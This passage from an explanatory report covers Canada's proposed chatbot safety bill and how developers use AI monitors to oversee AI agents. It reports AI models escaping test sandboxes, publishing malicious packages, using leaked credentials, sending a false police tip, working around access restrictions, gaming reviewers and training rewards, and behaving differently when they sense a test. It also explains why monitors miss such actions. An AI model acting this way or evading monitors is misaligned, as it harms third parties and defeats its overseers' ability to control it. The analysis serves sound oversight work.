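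Outsiders still know little about the conversations. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. OpenAI is contesting the order in court. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that an American journalist has obtained some of the conversations and concluded that the chatbot taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If that is right, a regulator could hardly learn it from statistics about flagged accounts.

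Several victims and their families are suing OpenAI. Altman has apologised for the company's failure to alert the police, but it is uncertain whether existing Canadian law required it to, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026).

### Canada's proposed law

*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the government introduced in June, would require large chatbot services to act when a user expresses suicidal ideation, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a person is available at that moment. This goes well beyond California's notice, and it is more disruptive when the software is wrong, for instance if it cuts off someone asking how to support a suicidal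 friend.

The bill does not require companies to report anyone to the police. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when they should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury to another person. Suspicion of a risk is a much lower standard than "credible and imminent planning", though the commission could recommend notification in only some of these cases. Companies would have to disclose how many times they had contacted the police and their criteria for doing so, "if any", so a company could comply by stating that it has none. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but objected that it does not require companies to report violent content, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*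 (2026).

The bill is ambiguous about scanning. One clause says that nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for "harmful content". But a chatbot can't interrupt a suicidal user, as the bill requires, unless software recognises what the user has written. The two provisions may be compatible, because the bill defines harmful content as material such as incitement to violence, which doesn't include an adult's account of their own suicidal thoughts. The bill also exempts private messaging on social media but not conversations with a chatbot. A company might therefore have to check what someone tells a chatbot, even though the law wouldn't cover the same words sent to a friend in a private message.

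When the commission assesses how a social media service labels AI-generated content, the bill requires it to consider how well the service avoids wrong labels. The bill has no equivalent requirement for false alarms in crisis interruptions, although the commission must take privacy and freedom of expression into account in its regulations and guidelines. Approved researchers could request data from a company, but only from an inventory that excludes the conversations, so they could count interruptions but not check whether any were justified.

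Much about the bill could still change. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, complains that it leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations (*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, defended the bill before a House of Commons committee in late November, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

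### What a lower threshold costs

Critics expect the bill to make companies report too much. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an advocacy group's opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will lead companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. The article gives no evidence for this prediction, but banks responded to similar incentives by reporting defensively. An AI company faces lawsuits and worldwide publicity if it fails to report a future killer, but will probably face no consequences if it reports a harmless teenager.

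People planning a killing are far rarer than people thinking of suicide, so referrals involve a much harsher version of the same arithmetic. Suppose that 100 of ChatGPT's 800 million users are planning one. The software flags 90 of them, along with 1 in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 80,000 people. Reviewers then apply one of two rules. Under the strict rule they refer 30% of the real planners and 0.1% of the others, and under the looser rule 80% and 2%. (All these figures are invented except the number of users.)

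| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planners referred to the police | 27 | 72 |
| Planners flagged but not referred | 63 | 18 |
| Other people referred | 80 | 1,600 |

The looser rule brings 45 more planners to the attention of the police, but it also adds 1,520 mistaken referrals, about 34 for each additional planner. Many people would accept that to prevent a murder, but whether they should depends largely on what a referral leads to. A discreet check of existing police records does limited harm, whereas 1,600 armed visits would probably injure someone. The police would also have to pick out the 72 planners among the 1,672 referrals, as they do with banks' defensive reports.

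Scanning also creates privacy risks for users who are never referred to anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that, to detect suicidal thoughts, a company may have to analyse conversations and keep sensitive mental health information that it would otherwise have no reason to store. Doing so could conflict with existing privacy law. Stored records can leak or end up in a lawsuit.

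Some people would also hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot if they expected it to call the police rather than suggest a phone number. The number of people a company can help depends on how many confide in the chatbot and how many of those its software recognises. If half of the people at risk confide in it and the software recognises 60% of them, the company reaches 30% of those at risk. If a lower threshold raises recognition to 80% but only 35% still confide, it reaches 28%. These figures are invented too, and the real effect could be much smaller. But the company's own statistics would show only the improvement in recognition, because they don't include people who keep quiet.

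The effect should be weaker if users know exactly what triggers a referral and know that talking about their own despair does not. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic in Canada, has complained that keeping children off chatbots leaves open what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour by a user of any age. Clear rules would also answer that complaint, but would-be attackers could read them and learn how to avoid a referral.

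OpenAI has promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems periodically and to be more open about its reports to the police. Solomon has asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to assess the company's new protocols. They would learn most by rereading a sample of cases that fell just short of a referral, as US Bank's investigators did with transactions just below the alert threshold. They would have learned little from the written criteria alone in June 2025, because "credible and imminent planning" must have sounded like a reasonable standard.

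## AI systems that monitor other AI systems

OpenAI's detectors look for dangerous users, but a model can now do damage itself, because companies let models browse websites, run commands and fill in forms. In July 2026, a Claude model made by the American AI company Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Nobody had told it to, and Anthropic took more than two months to notice.

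Developers try to catch such behaviour with AI monitors, which review another AI system's outputs or actions. The developer usually builds both systems, and sometimes uses the same model for both.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to run an AI monitor. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary.

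Companies that sign the code must carry out "post-market monitoring" once a model is on sale, including in their own products. They must consider a list of methods, such as user feedback, rewards for finding bugs and studying a model's hidden reasoning, but no single method is compulsory. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs appears only in a separate list of example safety measures. But the code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attack, which would be hard to demonstrate without some kind of filter.

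Each company also defines the levels of risk it will accept. These levels must be measurable and include a safety margin, but the code sets no figures, much as Ofcom's draft let platforms choose the balance between precision and recall.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Goodwin (2025), a law firm. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists its main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to ZwillGen, the largest developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A company could therefore get into trouble for failing to monitor its models as promised, and it can reduce its legal risk by promising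 less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish safety protocols and to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

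| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor models | Yes, after release, by methods the developer chooses | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Write a safety framework | Yes, for the regulator | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Let outsiders test the model | Yes, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |

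New York's law creates an office with rulemaking power inside the department that already requires state-chartered banks to test their monitoring scenarios and certify the results. If the office wanted developers to test their monitors in the same way, it could draw on the bank requirements.

### What the monitors do

A misuse classifier checks what users ask for and what the model answers. Anthropic's released models, for example, run with classifiers that block requests for malware. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, also describes monitors for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Anthropic, when a model under test tries to break out of its enclosed computing environment, or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

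Other monitors work offline, reading the records of finished tasks. They can't prevent anything, but their false alarms only take up a reviewer's time, while a live monitor's false alarms interrupt someone's work.

Companies often screen material with a detector that needs little computing power, then pass what it flags to one that needs more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a reasoning model, which judges whether they are dangerous. Anthropic used a similar arrangement in September 2026 to search for cases in which its models had broken into real computers during tests. Simple software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents Anthropic already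 knew about and no others of similar severity.

Human reviewers could not have done this search. Even at 20 seconds per transcript, one person would need almost 30 years of full-time work to read all 9.2 million, and 20 seconds is far too short, since the runs behind the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. The search is less convincing as proof that there were no other incidents, because it would have missed any case that Claude misjudged, and finding four known incidents again is easier than finding unknown ones.

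### Requests that classifiers wrongly block

Anthropic has published some figures on over-blocking by misuse classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (early 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that a language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The classifiers increased refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a January 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues lowered the refusal rate to 0.05%, partly by judging each answer together with the question that prompted it.

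At those rates, the older classifier would refuse 38,000 of 10 million requests and the newer one 5,000. Some of the refusals were presumably right, so the rates slightly overstate the errors. But dangerous requests are so rare that most of the blocked users were probably harmless. If 100 of the 10 million requests were dangerous and the newer classifier blocked 95 of them along with 5,000 others, fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be dangerous. (The 100 and the 95 are invented.) A developer can defend that figure because a biology student who has to rephrase a question loses little.

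Nobody can calculate how many dangerous requests get through, because the total number is unknown. Both papers instead report tests in which people tried to defeat the classifiers, for an estimated 3,000 hours in the earlier study and more than 1,700 in the later one. This is a tougher test than a sample of ordinary traffic, and it suits the problem because the users of greatest concern will also be trying to defeat the classifiers.

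AI developers have a stronger reason than social networks to avoid over-blocking. A platform that deletes a lawful post loses perhaps a few cents in advertising, but a programmer whose coding assistant keeps stopping may cancel the subscription and move to a competitor. Under the threshold formula, this higher cost of false positives will tend to raise developers' thresholds. Developers are therefore less likely than platforms to block too much and more likely to miss too many violations, as Meta's advertising business and TD Bank did.

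Users of a developer's internal systems, mostly its own employees, also want fewer interruptions. Anthropic trains its models partly in "environments", practice tasks with automatic scoring. Its monitors flagged environments where a model could cheat, and a person then reviewed each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer. It has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag.

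### Who chooses the tests and publishes the results

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its reviewers could check them. When US Bank had more alerts than its investigators could handle, it cut the number of alerts to match its staff. Anthropic instead froze changes to its environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of those in use, and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them. This was the more responsible choice, but it was voluntary, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic described it.

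Most of the evidence about AI monitors also comes from the developer, which decides which behaviours count as violations, sets the threshold, picks the test cases and writes the report. Officials learn somewhat more than the public. California's developers can submit their risk assessments confidentially, and the bill text reproduced by Sidley exempts some reports from the state's public records law. Under the EU code, companies must give the regulator at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if it asks. Officials can use five samples to judge whether a test makes sense, but not to establish an error rate.

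Anthropic's early conclusions about its models were more favourable than its later ones, though nothing in its reports suggests that it rigged its figures. In July 2026 it disclosed three break-ins and attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. After more analysis, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue. It also published the full transcript of the worst case, so others can check this judgement.

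In another correction, Anthropic revised what an earlier risk report had said about classifier coverage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A classifier's error rate is irrelevant to conversations that never pass through it, as TD Bank's unmonitored payments also showed. On the same contractor platforms, a few workers had used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable, and it ran there for about two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the workers' access from an outside tip and then shut it off within 90 minutes.

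Models can also learn to exploit the tests, even if no one at the company intends it. In February 2026, a model Anthropic was training began adding notes addressed to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had no reviewer. It also earned a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the habit. If a developer uses a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, the model may learn to evade detection rather than stop the behaviour being monitored. Anthropic altered the monitor it uses in training to reduce that risk.

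### When two monitors miss the same thing

A developer that worries about misses can add a second monitor. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a share m of the bad actions. If their errors are independent, both miss m² of them, so two monitors that each miss 10% together miss 1%. Errors that two systems make on the same items more often than chance would produce are called correlated errors. With a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones,

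share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Missed by both, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor catches fewer than half of the actions that the first one missed. A weaker second monitor can be the better addition if it misses different actions. If the first monitor misses 10%, adding one that misses 20% independently would cut the joint misses to 2%.

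The formula applies when either monitor can stop an action by itself. If a person has to confirm each flag first, the reviewers' misses add to the software's. When the software misses 10% of bad actions and reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of the correct flags, 19% of bad actions get through. Human confirmation reduces false alarms but lets more bad actions through, as with the dismissed flags at Anthropic.

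Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more of the same errors. But the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them, so buying a monitor from a competitor may help less than expected.

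The 60% can't be used as ρ in the formula, because it measures agreement only among wrong answers. Answering exam questions is also very different from monitoring an agent at work. Kim and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt the 1%, but they don't establish the right number.

### A monitor that believed the model

One of the break-ins that Anthropic investigated shows how a monitor can repeat the mistake of the model it watches. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the exercise and a misconfiguration left it connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their code, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked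 from one of them to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught this incident and two others. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents. Another set of classifiers, which stop dangerous actions in products such as its coding tool, would have blocked two. The new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's account that nothing was real and classified its actions as harmless.

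Three cases are too few to show that the monitors are reliable, since a monitor that misses 30% of incidents would still catch all three about a third of the time. The company had also designed some of these monitors after the incidents, with such behaviour in mind.

When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each command without the earlier reasoning, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model's training alone therefore didn't cause the error. Much of it came from the model's earlier reasoning, which the offline monitor was also reading. A second monitor that sees only the commands and their results should make errors that are more independent of the first monitor's, even if it is the same model. It would miss any evidence of intent in the reasoning, which is a reason to run both.

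### Models that prefer answers like their own

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, and the graders may favour models similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured models' similarity by how much their mistakes overlap, adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. After controlling for the graded models' capability, they still found that models gave higher scores to models that resembled them. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

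A judge that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since those answers may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues distinguished bias from better answers by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was correct. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. The bias remained on questions the judge had itself answered incorrectly. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong, but they were more biased on the ones they did. Having the judge reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

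A monitor built from the same model as the agent will be accurate on most actions but least likely to flag the ones that the model misinterprets, which are the ones it is meant to catch. This weakness would barely affect the monitor's average accuracy, just as a detector's overall error rate can hide a failure in one dialect.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of less dramatic failure that are more informative about routine monitoring. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on somebody's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government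 agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but outsiders can't easily check this because it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

The sensitive form was for tips on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reached on 18 July. The model had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

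The model's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions", so a monitor that checked the model's actions against its instructions might well have allowed this one. Meta's staff had the same difficulty with scams that violated the intent of a policy but not its wording.

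Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and the BBC. Anthropic itself says it told the police on 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days.

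The new reporting deadlines would have made little difference, because they start when a developer learns of an incident. Even New York's 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the last nine days. This tip probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident anyway, because the legal definitions concentrate on death, injury and catastrophic risk. When an incident does count, according to IRMI, a New York report must give its date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The date would let the state work out how long detection took. No state law limits how long detection can take, and a developer that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

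Anthropic had the record of the tip all along. It acknowledged in August that its monitoring had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk tests live but otherwise reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for estimating how common a behaviour is, but it is likely to miss a single rare event. If a company reviews 5% of its transcripts, it has a 5% chance of seeing any particular one.

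The company responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in testing, but they were designed for those cases, so a better test will be whether they block new kinds of mistakes. Cutting off internet access doesn't depend on a monitor detecting anything, but it makes the evaluations less realistic.

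### Replaying the evidence

An AI developer can record everything an agent reads, writes and does, which gives it an advantage over banks and social networks. A bank sees only the payments that pass through it, not what the customer was thinking. Under the EU code, developers should keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that such information is often lost or overwritten by the time a company realises there has been an incident.

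A developer can also rerun an incident with the facts changed, which a money-laundering investigator can't do. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the break-ins, changed the evidence and watched what they did. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when the evidence that the network was real became stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Developers can use such reruns to tell a misunderstanding from recklessness, and to measure a monitor's recall on hundreds of versions of one rare event.

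Records are useful only if somebody searches them properly. Anthropic's first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts that the company thought might have involved internet access. The search missed another group of transcripts that also involved access, including an incident from January. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer. TD Bank's monitoring gap was discovered in a similar way.

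Replays have a more serious weakness, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently. Bank customers and advertisers, by contrast, normally don't know when someone is testing a detector on them. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from its tests for blackmail and similar behaviour. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and the company doubted that the results represented real situations. Haiku 4.5 later wrote to the Philadelphia police with a tip. Anthropic's tests covered far more extreme behaviour and might not have predicted the tip even if they had worked.

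This problem makes improvement hard to measure. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They may be less dangerous than the 30% rate suggests if they would have stopped on a real network. But during the actual break-in, Mythos 5 had also written, wrongly, that it was in a simulation.

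Meta could clean up the results of ad searches it knew regulators would run. An AI model may behave better under examination even if its developer is entirely honest, so a surprise inspection has to come without warning to the company and look like ordinary use to the model.

### Why developers need outside checks as well

AI monitors are still worth having. They can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, stop an action before it happens and apply the same standard at any hour. Human reviewers could read far fewer transcripts. Much of what the public knows about the monitors' failures comes from a developer that used them, found problems and published the results. Penalizing every disclosed failure might lead other developers to look less hard for problems.

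Yet outsiders exposed many of the failures described here, or prompted the company to find them. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment led Anthropic to search its own records in July. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 separately and found that it went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so that rate doesn't describe ordinary use. Anthropic's testing before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious.

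Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, said that Anthropic's October disclosure was encouraging but showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Outside testers also need to take care, since the institute's test did real harm and an outside partner had built the misconfigured exercises. Anthropic now asks such partners to check that the environment is sealed before each test, to make sure the task can be solved, and to run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model strays.

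An outside check of an AI monitor would need to examine which systems the monitor covers, how it performs on cases its builders haven't seen, and what reviewers did with its flags. Readers of a developer's report usually have to take these on trust. An outsider would have to plant known violations in ordinary traffic, count how many the monitor caught, and reread a random sample of what it passed. Reading the developer's test results would not be enough, for the reasons raised in Britain's argument over audits and independent testing.

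The EU code gives independent evaluators free access to a company's most capable models, including their written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies don't have to give this access for a model that they show to be as safe as an earlier one. They can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But the code doesn't give evaluators access to records of what the models have been doing inside the company, such as those in which Anthropic found the police tip.

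METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has that kind of access for the four break-ins. It had already reviewed a risk report that Anthropic (2025) published on its models' potential for sabotage. Under the new agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation was to run for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can agree to extend. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but no law requires Anthropic to give it access.
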